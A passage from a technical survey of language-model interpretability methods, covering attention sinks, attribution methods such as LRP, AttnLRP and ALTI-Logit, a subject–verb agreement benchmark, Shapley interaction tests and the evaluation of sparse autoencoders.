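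A sink's value vector can still affect a head's output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that also process sound and images, and found that the sinks' value vectors were short but had a consistent structure. Turning the heads' outputs toward the sink's direction improved performance, so even these short vectors may be useful to the model. Sinks with short vectors also appear outside decoder-only models. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a sink token added to diffusion language models, which generate text by repeated refinement, drew a large share of attention in the middle layers and had an unusually short value vector.

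The most direct recent test of attention scores in large language models is *Contribution Weights* (2026). Its score multiplies the attention weight by the relative length of the value vector and by how well that vector aligns with the head's output. If we measure length relative to the output, this is

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(h_j) \rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{head}_i \rVert}\, \cos\big(f(h_j), \mathrm{head}_i\big).$$

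These scores sum to one and can be negative. In the three-token example, they are 0.10 for "The", 1.05 for "keys" and −0.14 for "cabinet" (rounding brings the total to 1.01). In interventions on several models and tasks, contribution weights consistently identified critical tokens better than scores based on attention alone. So the basic objection to raw attention weights applies to large language models as well as to the classifiers of 2019.

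This finding differs from Jain and Wallace's because it concerns which score best describes a given computation, not whether other weights would have led to the same prediction. The new score is also local, since it measures a token's share in one head's output. A vector that points against that output need not lower the score of "are", because the output's effect depends on later layers.

### Where attention patterns are useful

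Small weights are often easier to interpret than large ones. If a head at "cabinet" gives "keys" a weight of 0.001, it takes almost nothing from that position unless the value vector is extremely long. Information about "keys" may still reach "cabinet" through another head, or through "to", whose hidden state can already encode that "keys" is plural.

Attention can also serve as a signal without explaining the model's behavior. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* uses sink scores to detect hallucinations. Such a detector needs only a reliable correlation between the scores and hallucination, and it can fail on new data for the same reasons as a probe.

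When explaining a model, attention patterns are most useful for choosing what to test. If a head at "cabinet" attends strongly to "keys", a researcher can keep its attention weights fixed and replace only the value vector from "keys" with the one from "key" in the singular sentence. If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are", the head was carrying information that affects the verb, most likely the subject's number.

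## Dividing a prediction among input words and model components

Additive attribution methods take a number from the model's output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and divide it into contributions from words or model components that add up to that number. For "The keys to the cabinet", a method might give +3.0 to "keys", −1.2 to "cabinet" and +0.2 to everything else, for a total of 2.0. Unlike an attention weight, each contribution can be positive or negative and is in the same units as the prediction.

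Requiring the contributions to add up to the right total is a weak requirement, because infinitely many sets of numbers add up to 2.0. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the steps of a transformer that do more than add their inputs.

### Contributions to the difference between two words

"Keys" may raise the scores of both "are" and "is" simply because a verb is likely to come soon. Subtracting one logit from the other removes this shared part. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, compute the contribution of a word $s$ as

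$$\Delta_{(\text{are} - \text{is}) \leftarrow s} = \Delta_{\text{are} \leftarrow s} - \Delta_{\text{is} \leftarrow s}.$$

Part of the division is exact. Given the attention weights, a head at position $i$ adds $(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) \cdot a_{ij} f(h_j)$ to the difference for each token $j$, apart from the final normalisation. In the three-token example from the discussion of attention, these contributions correspond to the first entries of the weighted vectors, and they add up to the head's contribution.

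The hidden state $h_j$ already mixes information from several words, so a method has to trace it back to the input. The computation in between includes attention weights that themselves depend on the words, normalisation steps that divide a hidden state by its own standard deviation, and the non-linear functions in the MLP blocks. To keep the contributions additive, the method must hold some of these quantities constant or adopt a rule for dividing them among the words.

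### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced an early method of this kind for LSTMs, contextual decomposition. A researcher picks a word or phrase, and the method splits every hidden state into a part $\beta_t$ that comes from the phrase and a part $\gamma_t$ that comes from everything else:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot \beta_t + u_w \cdot \gamma_t + b_w.$$

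Linear steps act on each part separately. For a non-linear function such as tanh, the method averages over the orders in which the parts could enter. With only two parts, the phrase's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta) + \tanh(\beta + \gamma) - \tanh(\gamma)\big].$$

An LSTM also multiplies its stored values by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much it keeps. This creates products of a $\beta$ term and a $\gamma$ term, which belong to neither part alone. The original method counts them as part of $\gamma$. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) therefore describes the decomposition as an approximation of a word's impact.

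*Analysing Neural Language Models* argues that the original rule discards relevant information. The correct verb form depends on the subject, but the words between the subject and the verb help determine when the network should use the subject's number. The paper's generalised rule credits the phrase with products in which the phrase supplies the content and other words supply only the gate.

Such choices can greatly change the numbers. The same paper tried two ways of averaging. The first always adds the network's bias terms (constants added regardless of the input) before anything else, and the second uses every order. It then left out all products involving the biases. In simple sentences with a singular subject, the subject's contribution favoured the correct verb 7.7 percent of the time with the first method and 69.7 percent with the second, although the paper's main conclusions held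 with both.

In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) extended the method to an LSTM with an attention head. They assigned $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$ to the phrase and the rest of the attention weights to $\gamma$. Models with and without attention behaved differently, and one difference was incorrect attributions for plural subjects. One weakness of the rule is that it gives a share of the weights even to a phrase with no effect on the attention scores, because softmax turns zeros into equal positive numbers.

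### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015 and began in image recognition, works backward from the output. It gives the output a relevance equal to its value and passes this relevance down one layer at a time. If a linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

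Each output's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they added to it. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose the input from "keys" is 2 and the input from "cabinet" is 1. Neuron A has the weights 1.5 and −1, so its value is $3 - 1 = 2$. Neuron B has the weights 0.5 and 1, so its value is $1 + 1 = 2$. The difference between the scores for "are" and "is" is $2A - 0.5B = 3$, so A has a relevance of 4 and B has a relevance of −1.

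| | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 3/2 × 4 = 6 | 1/2 × (−1) = −0.5 | 5.5 |
| cabinet | −1/2 × 4 = −2 | 1/2 × (−1) = −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Sum | 4 | −1 | 3 |

In a purely linear network like this one, a word's relevance equals the effect of removing it. If we set the input from "keys" to zero, the difference between the verbs falls from 3 to −2.5, a drop of 5.5. If A had a bias of 1, the difference would be 5 and the extra 2 would be the bias's score, so the words' scores would add up to the output only if we included the scores of the biases.

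At a non-linear function with one input and one output, LRP passes all the relevance through unchanged. This can hide how words affect each other. Suppose a neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, and "keys" adds 2 to its input while "cabinet" subtracts 3. The neuron's value is zero, so it has no relevance to pass on and neither word gets a score from it, even though its value would be 2 without "cabinet".

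*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations, and extended LRP to transformers with new rules that treat the attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalisation as constants. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that one can then compute the relevances by multiplying each input by its gradient, using an ordinary gradient calculation on a slightly modified model.

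Holding the attention weights constant leaves out why a head attends where it does. If a head at "cabinet" attends to "keys" only because of the word "to", then "to" helped to produce "are", but LRP assigns it no relevance for this. LRP can also miss the effect of word order, which agreement depends on. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions for transformers ignore positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position, and so lose the relevance that belongs to position.

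### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance flow through the attention weights as well. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and AttnLRP gives half of the product's relevance to each factor. The half that goes to the weights then has to pass back through softmax. If $x_i$ is the attention score that enters softmax, $s_i$ the weight that comes out and $\hat R_i$ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

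$$R_i = x_i \Big( \hat R_i - s_i \sum_j \hat R_j \Big).$$

AttnLRP approximates softmax with a linear function at the current input. It then splits the relevance of the attention scores equally between queries and keys, so relevance also reaches words that influenced where the head attended. It still treats the standard deviation in normalisation as a constant.

The relevances leaving softmax generally do not add up to those that entered it. For example, if the scores of all $N$ tokens are zero, the formula assigns them no relevance, although softmax still gives each token a weight of $1/N$. Achtibat and colleagues argue that these weights show a bias built into softmax, and that this bias should absorb the missing relevance. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP on differences between two logits to analyse failures of large language models. It accepts the loss of strict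 conservation on the grounds that AttnLRP's attributions are more faithful than those of the alternatives.

AttnLRP also scores single neurons, and researchers can test these scores by intervening on the neurons. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", Achtibat and colleagues found a neuron that responds to words about cold. Switching it off removed the prediction "Arctic", and activating other neurons changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

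The equal split can give different explanations for two networks that always produce the same output, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If a network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the last factor gets 12 and the first two get 6 each. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, the first factor gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The paper confirms this on two small image classifiers that shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The correlation between their attributions was 0.79.

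A faithful explanation should generally depend on how a network computes its output, and a defender of AttnLRP could cite this principle in reply. But it hardly applies to the order in which a computer multiplies three numbers.

### ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit, the method that Ferrando and colleagues proposed in 2023, follows the residual stream. For every layer, it computes how much each hidden state adds to the logit through the attention block at the last position. It then estimates what share of each of those hidden states comes from each input word. In their example, two hidden states add 10 and 4 to the logit of the next word. The word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is

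$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6.$$

The method finds the shares by treating each hidden state as a weighted average of the hidden states one layer below. Like attention rollout, it multiplies these weights through the layers, but it calculates them from the vectors that the attention block adds up instead of from raw attention weights.

Like LRP, ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights and standard deviations constant. It also doesn't divide the output of the MLP blocks among words, so the total is

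$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_\ell R_{\mathrm{MLP},\ell} = \mathrm{logit}(w),$$

apart from biases. This could matter a good deal for agreement, because Ferrando and colleagues themselves found that MLP blocks help models predict grammatically acceptable words. If an MLP block at "cabinet" turns information about a plural subject into a higher score for "are", the credit stays with the block and never reaches "keys".

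*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) also objects that a single share per pair of tokens does not show which information came from which token. If half of a hidden state comes from "keys", ALTI-Logit gives "keys" half of that state's contribution to "are", even if the half from "keys" concerns locks and the other half carries the grammatical number. DecompX instead keeps a separate vector for each input word through all layers. It includes the MLP blocks by replacing each non-linear function with a straight line through the origin that gives the correct value at the current input. The sums remain exact, but the method still treats attention weights as constants, and the line reveals no more than LRP's rule does about what a neuron would have done without one of the words.

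### An agreement benchmark

Each of these methods had done well in its own authors' comparisons, but nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with LRP before Arras and colleagues. They used subject–verb agreement because the word that determines the verb's form is known from grammar. Their benchmark has 28,786 Wikipedia sentences from the collection that Linzen and colleagues began, each with one to four attractors. A parser identified the subjects. About 67 percent of the verbs are plural.

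They tested two models each from the BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, which chose the right verb form 92 to 97 percent of the time. For each correct prediction, they divided the difference between the two verb forms among the input tokens. They then compared the scores with the known subject in four ways:

- Pointing game: is the subject among the two tokens with the highest scores?
- Reciprocal rank: one divided by the subject's rank, so first place counts 1 and second place 0.5.
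- Relevance mass: what share of all positive relevance falls on the subject?
- Per-token accuracy: how often does a token have the expected sign, positive for the subject and zero or negative for all others?

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient at each token, and the random scores are a chance baseline.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
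|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Chance is lower for BERT because it receives the whole sentence, while the other models receive only the part before the verb, typically eight or nine tokens. ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama 3. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between these two models, which have similar designs. They noticed that on Llama 3 ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the marker at the start of the text, which is a typical attention sink. The best method for an older model may therefore not be the best for a new one.

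The pointing game gives a similar ranking. On relevance mass, LRP slightly beats ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, but no method exceeds 0.41 on any model, so even with the best method, most positive relevance falls on words other than the subject. On per-token accuracy, all three decomposition methods do worse than random scores. Arras and colleagues conclude that the sign of a score is a poor way to separate the subject from other words.

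The benchmark also corrects an earlier one, in which Ferrando and colleagues labelled the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to another verb. In "The guard says the keys to the cabinet are", they would have labelled "guard" instead of "keys". They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, but correcting the labels raised it to 0.81.

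### Is the subject what the model relied on?

The benchmark assumes that a model which chooses the right verb does so because of the subject. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) made a similar assumption in an earlier agreement test, described in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. But they also warned that a good explanation should reflect what the model relies on, which may differ from what a person would rely on. In a corpus of newsgroup posts, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" are in posts about electronics, so a classifier will probably learn the name as a clue to the topic, though no human annotator would mark it as relevant.

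The attractors rule out the nearest-noun rule, because it would give wrong predictions, and Arras and colleagues leave wrong predictions out. The first-noun rule remains possible, since the subject is often the first noun. Words like "many" or "these" can also reveal the subject's number. Ferrando and colleagues excluded two sets of test sentences because a model could have used the quantifier instead of the noun.

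A language model may predict the correct verb form without relying on any input word. *Analysing Neural Language Models* used its version of contextual decomposition to isolate either the subject's contribution to an LSTM's prediction or that of the biases in the network's gates. The table gives the percentage of sentences like "The boys near the car greet" in which the correct verb form scored higher than the incorrect one.

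| Subject | Attractor | Full model | Subject only | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

This network predicts a singular verb by default and needs evidence from the subject only to predict a plural one. Frequency does not explain the default, since the plural forms of these verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms in the training text. A faithful attribution for a singular sentence would therefore give much of the credit to the biases, which would lower its benchmark score. We don't know whether GPT-2 or Llama 3 has such a default, but reporting the scores separately for singular and plural subjects would give some indication.

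Poerner and colleagues used a second criterion that makes a weaker assumption. The highest-scoring word only has to be a noun with the grammatical number that the model predicted, whether or not the prediction is right. If a model wrongly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", a good explanation should point to "cabinet".

The agreement benchmark is therefore an imperfect test of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human-provided answers out of such tests applies to it. Large differences between methods on the same model still need an explanation. It would be odd for AttnLRP to rank the subject so high if Llama 3 mostly relied on something else.

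### Deleting words

Deletion tests don't require knowing the correct scores. A researcher removes the highest-scoring words first, recording the model's output after each step, then repeats this with the lowest-scoring words first. If the ranking is faithful, the original prediction should change after few deletions in the first run and only after many in the second. A simpler comparison is leave-one-out, which measures how the output changes when a single word is removed.

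You et al. ran both tests on BERT models trained to judge film reviews. The correlation in the table is with leave-one-out. The deletion score is the difference between the two runs, and higher is better.

| Ranking | Correlation, sentences | Deletion score, sentences | Correlation, full reviews | Deletion score, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
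| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |

On single sentences, holding the attention weights constant brings LRP much closer to leave-one-out, though AttnLRP does slightly better in the deletion test. You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its rule for softmax, especially in the middle and later layers. On full reviews, leave-one-out gets less than half the deletion score of either version of LRP. A likely reason is that long reviews repeat their verdict, so removing one word barely changes the prediction and gives little basis for ranking words. The two tests define importance differently, and a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

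Both tests also run the model on text unlike its training data. Deleting "keys" leaves "The to the cabinet". If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing subject or the broken sentence. You et al. hid words with the attention mask instead of deleting them, but acknowledge that this too may produce unfamiliar inputs.

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) describes the alternatives for replacing a missing word. Researchers can use a fixed stand-in, such as a vector of zeros or a padding token, or they can average the results over random replacements. These can be drawn independently of the remaining words or chosen to fit the context. Independent replacements still produce odd sentences. Fitting replacements look natural but may bring back the information that the test was supposed to remove. In "These keys to the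 cabinet", nearly any noun that fits after "these" is plural, so a model that relied entirely on "keys" would still predict "are" after that word was replaced. Some researchers therefore reject fitting replacements, arguing that removing a word should break its connection with the rest of the input.

### When words interact

An additive explanation gives each word one number, which is awkward when a word's effect depends on another word. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a score of 0 with no words, 2 for "good", 0 for "not", and −2 for "not good".

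Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a standard way to divide such a result. They add the words one at a time, record how much each word changes the output, and average over all possible orders. For $n$ words,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all words. Contextual decomposition uses the same averaging to share out a non-linear function. For "not good" there are only two orders:

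$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2 - 0) = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2 - 2) = -2.$$

The values add up to −2, as they should, but "good" gets zero even though it raises the score by 2 on its own and lowers it by 2 after "not". Leave-one-out gives −2 for "good" and −4 for "not", which add up to −6 instead of −2.

The missing piece is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that remains after we subtract the separate effects:

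$$\Gamma = v(\text{not good}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{good}) + v(\varnothing) = -2 - 0 - 2 + 0 = -4.$$

"Good" now contributes 2, "not" contributes 0, and the combination contributes −4. The Shapley values had divided this −4 equally between the two words, which cancelled the 2 from "good". In longer sentences, the Shapley interaction index averages $\Gamma$ over all subsets of the other words. The number of subsets doubles with each additional word, so exact calculation is practical only for short sentences.

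Subject-verb agreement also depends on interactions between words. "Keys" supports "are" in "the keys by the cabinet", but it should have little effect on the verb in "the cabinet by the keys". An additive attribution can give "keys" different scores in the two phrases, but it doesn't show which other words caused the difference.

### Testing interaction methods on formal grammars

To find out which interaction methods work, Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks on artificial languages with known rules. In the first language, the first two symbols of a string must be identical and the rest are random. The second, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. The networks had to tell correct strings from strings with one changed symbol, and reached 100 percent accuracy on training and test data. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can reach this accuracy only by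 relying on the grammar. They report results for an LSTM and say they observed similar results for transformers.

A good method should assign the strongest interaction to the two symbols that the rule connects, such as an opening bracket and its partner. Each symbol's score is based on where its partner ranks among its interactions with all the other symbols, rescaled so that 1 means the partner came first and 0.5 is about what random scores would give. Group ablation removes both symbols and records the change in the output. Archipelago removes everything except the pair. Integrated Hessians use second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes with another. The table gives results for Dyck-2 with three kinds of replacement for removed symbols.

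| Method | Zeros | Other bracket type | Brackets that fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |

The choice of replacement matters more than which of the first three methods is used. The Shapley interaction index is barely better than chance when zeros replace the removed brackets, but it is perfect when each removed bracket becomes one of the other type, such as a square bracket for a round one. This is probably because perfect accuracy on strings of brackets does not determine how a network responds to a vector of zeros, which is not a bracket. Results on the simpler language were equally uneven. Archipelago scored 1.00 with replacements from incorrect strings and 0.24 with replacements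 from correct ones, while Integrated Hessians scored 0.31 and 1.00 respectively.

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They limited the sentences to 14 words so that they could compute the Shapley indices exactly. This time they checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically. The best score was 0.76, for group ablation with padding tokens. Zeros, which had done badly on brackets, were now among the best replacements, scoring 0.70 to 0.75 with group ablation and the two Shapley indices. When replacements were drawn from real text, group ablation scored about 0.5, no better than chance.

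The settings that worked best on brackets were therefore a poor guide to which would work best on English. Either the methods became less faithful, or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical dependencies than the test assumes, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. The match between a sentence's interactions and its grammar also correlated only weakly (0.14) with RoBERTa's judgment of the sentence. A method that has proved faithful on a small, controlled task may not be faithful on a large language model, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the attribution generalisation problem.

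## Dividing hidden states into sparse features

Attribution methods divide a prediction among words or components that the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns which parts to divide a hidden state into. It learns a dictionary of directions from many hidden states of one layer and represents each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the hidden state has dimensions. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will have a single meaning, such as "plural subject".

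### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately, while the language model stays frozen. It processes a hidden state $h$ in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies $h$ by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per feature.
2. A sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The rest are the strengths of the active features.
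3. The decoder multiplies each strength $z_j$ by that feature's direction $d_j$ and adds up the results.

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

In the original design, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

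The pentagon from the discussion of superposition shows why the sparsity rule is necessary. Suppose only the first of the five features is active, with strength 1. Projecting the hidden state onto the five directions gives 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, and the two values of 0.31 are interference. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so adding a bias of −0.31 before applying it removes the interference. The bias also lowers the first strength to 0.69, which the encoder can correct with larger weights. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers, so with $k = 1$ it keeps only the first feature, at its correct strength of 1. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest numbers across a whole batch, so some hidden states can have more active features than others. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also reconstruct the hidden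 state from only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages it to put general features there.

The features have no labels at first. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) labeled a feature by collecting up to 15 passages on which it was most active and having a language model briefly describe what the passages had in common. Such a label describes the inputs that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the output.

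### Are features the right units?

Researchers make the dictionary larger than the hidden state because they assume superposition, and they interpret each feature separately because they assume decomposability. Training doesn't guarantee that either assumption holds, because it will produce some dictionary that lowers the loss whether or not the model uses those directions.

The method requires stronger assumptions for some uses than for others. An autoencoder can find some real features if the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis holds, which says that some concepts are directions. If an auditor searches the dictionary for a dangerous concept, finds nothing and concludes that the model lacks it, the auditor is relying on the strong version, which says that all concepts are directions. There are several reasons to doubt that a list of features could be complete.

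The penalty can favour features that combine directions the model keeps separate. Suppose a model encodes 1,000 nouns and two grammatical numbers along 1,002 perpendicular directions, one for each. With one feature per direction, the hidden state for "keys" is the sum of "key" and "plural", each with strength 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature for "plural key", pointing halfway between the two directions, would have strength $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room for all 2,000 combinations, training can lower the penalty by learning them instead of the 1,002 separate features, and the resulting features may not cover combinations missing from the training data. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one feature for every hidden state would reconstruct them all perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model is organised.

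Some parts of a computation may also have no description in terms of the text. A program that goes through a list needs a counter, and someone who saw only the inputs that produced a certain counter value might never guess what the counter is for. Other knowledge may not appear in hidden states. A model can make verbs agree with their subjects without having a feature for that rule, because its weights can implement the rule by turning "plural" into a higher score for "are".

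### The usual measures

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers evaluate autoencoders indirectly. Four measures are common.

- Explained variance measures reconstruction, as it does for natural language autoencoders.
- Automated interpretability, or autointerp, tests a feature's description. A second language model reads it and predicts on which new passages the feature is active. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that do not, so guessing would be right half the time.
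- Sparse probing selects the $k$ features whose average strength differs most between examples with and without a concept, and trains a linear probe on those features alone. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means that one feature captures most of the concept.
- RAVEL tests targeted editing with an interchange intervention. A learned mask selects some of the features active at "Paris" and replaces their strengths with those at "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. The score is the average of success on the target attribute and preservation of the others.

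RAVEL is the only one of the four that tests whether the model uses the features.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues first trained autoencoders on artificial hidden states whose features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each hidden state was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and target number of active features. They then compared every true feature with the closest direction in the learned dictionary.

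In one version, the most common features were active in 6 percent of hidden states and the rarest in about three per million. The TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka architectures all explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them very common.

In the other version, all features were equally common. TopK then recovered 99.9 percent of them, so it had missed features before mainly because they were rare. Rarity cannot explain the failure of the other three, which still recovered almost nothing, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK, for instance, found 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit for each hidden state makes it harder for training to find other dictionaries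 that reconstruct well.

Features may interfere with each other more in this test than in a real language model, which would make the test harder than the real task in that respect. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 19 other active features add interference of about $0.1\sqrt{19} = 0.44$ to a feature of strength 1. In Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives 0.26 even with 160 active features. Real features aren't random directions, though, and nobody knows how many are active at once. We therefore can't infer from this experiment what share of a language model's features these architectures find, but it shows that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all of the features.

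### Autoencoders with random parts

On real hidden states, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one part was fixed at or kept near random values. With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay random and only the encoder learns. With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, while its threshold and decoder direction are learned. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

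On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the partly random autoencoders came close to the trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues report explained variance of 0.79 for the partly random autoencoders against 0.85 for the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The partly random autoencoders' scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did this well on every measure. All scores are averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active features.

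| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 feature | Sparse probing, 5 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Training therefore had some effect on these measures, but the differences were often small.

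The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal about real features, which makes its high RAVEL score less surprising. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting point, but a direction can still move part of the way toward a feature. If $r$ is the starting point and $f$ is a true feature at right angles to it, the direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ is permitted and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which permits a similarity of at most 0.31 with such a feature, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68, so a decoder can still score fairly well on this measure when its directions stay close to random ones.

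In each of the other two baselines, only half of the autoencoder is trained. Sparse probing uses only the feature strengths, which the encoder computes, so an autoencoder with a frozen decoder can do well on it. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will also match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. That is the right conclusion, because a measure that barely distinguishes trained features from partly random ones cannot show whether the trained ones are real. They also infer that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real hidden states, because partly random TopK autoencoders were again competitive with trained ones there. But this inference relies on the same measures they have just shown to be inadequate.

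### An audit of SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for comparing autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its evaluations. They include autointerp, RAVEL and two versions of sparse probing, one with 5 datasets and a newer one with 113. The other two work by removing features:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.
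- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most to the probe for one class, such as one profession. It then compares the damage to that probe with the damage to the probes for other classes.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single-run scores must differ by about

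$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95 percent level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
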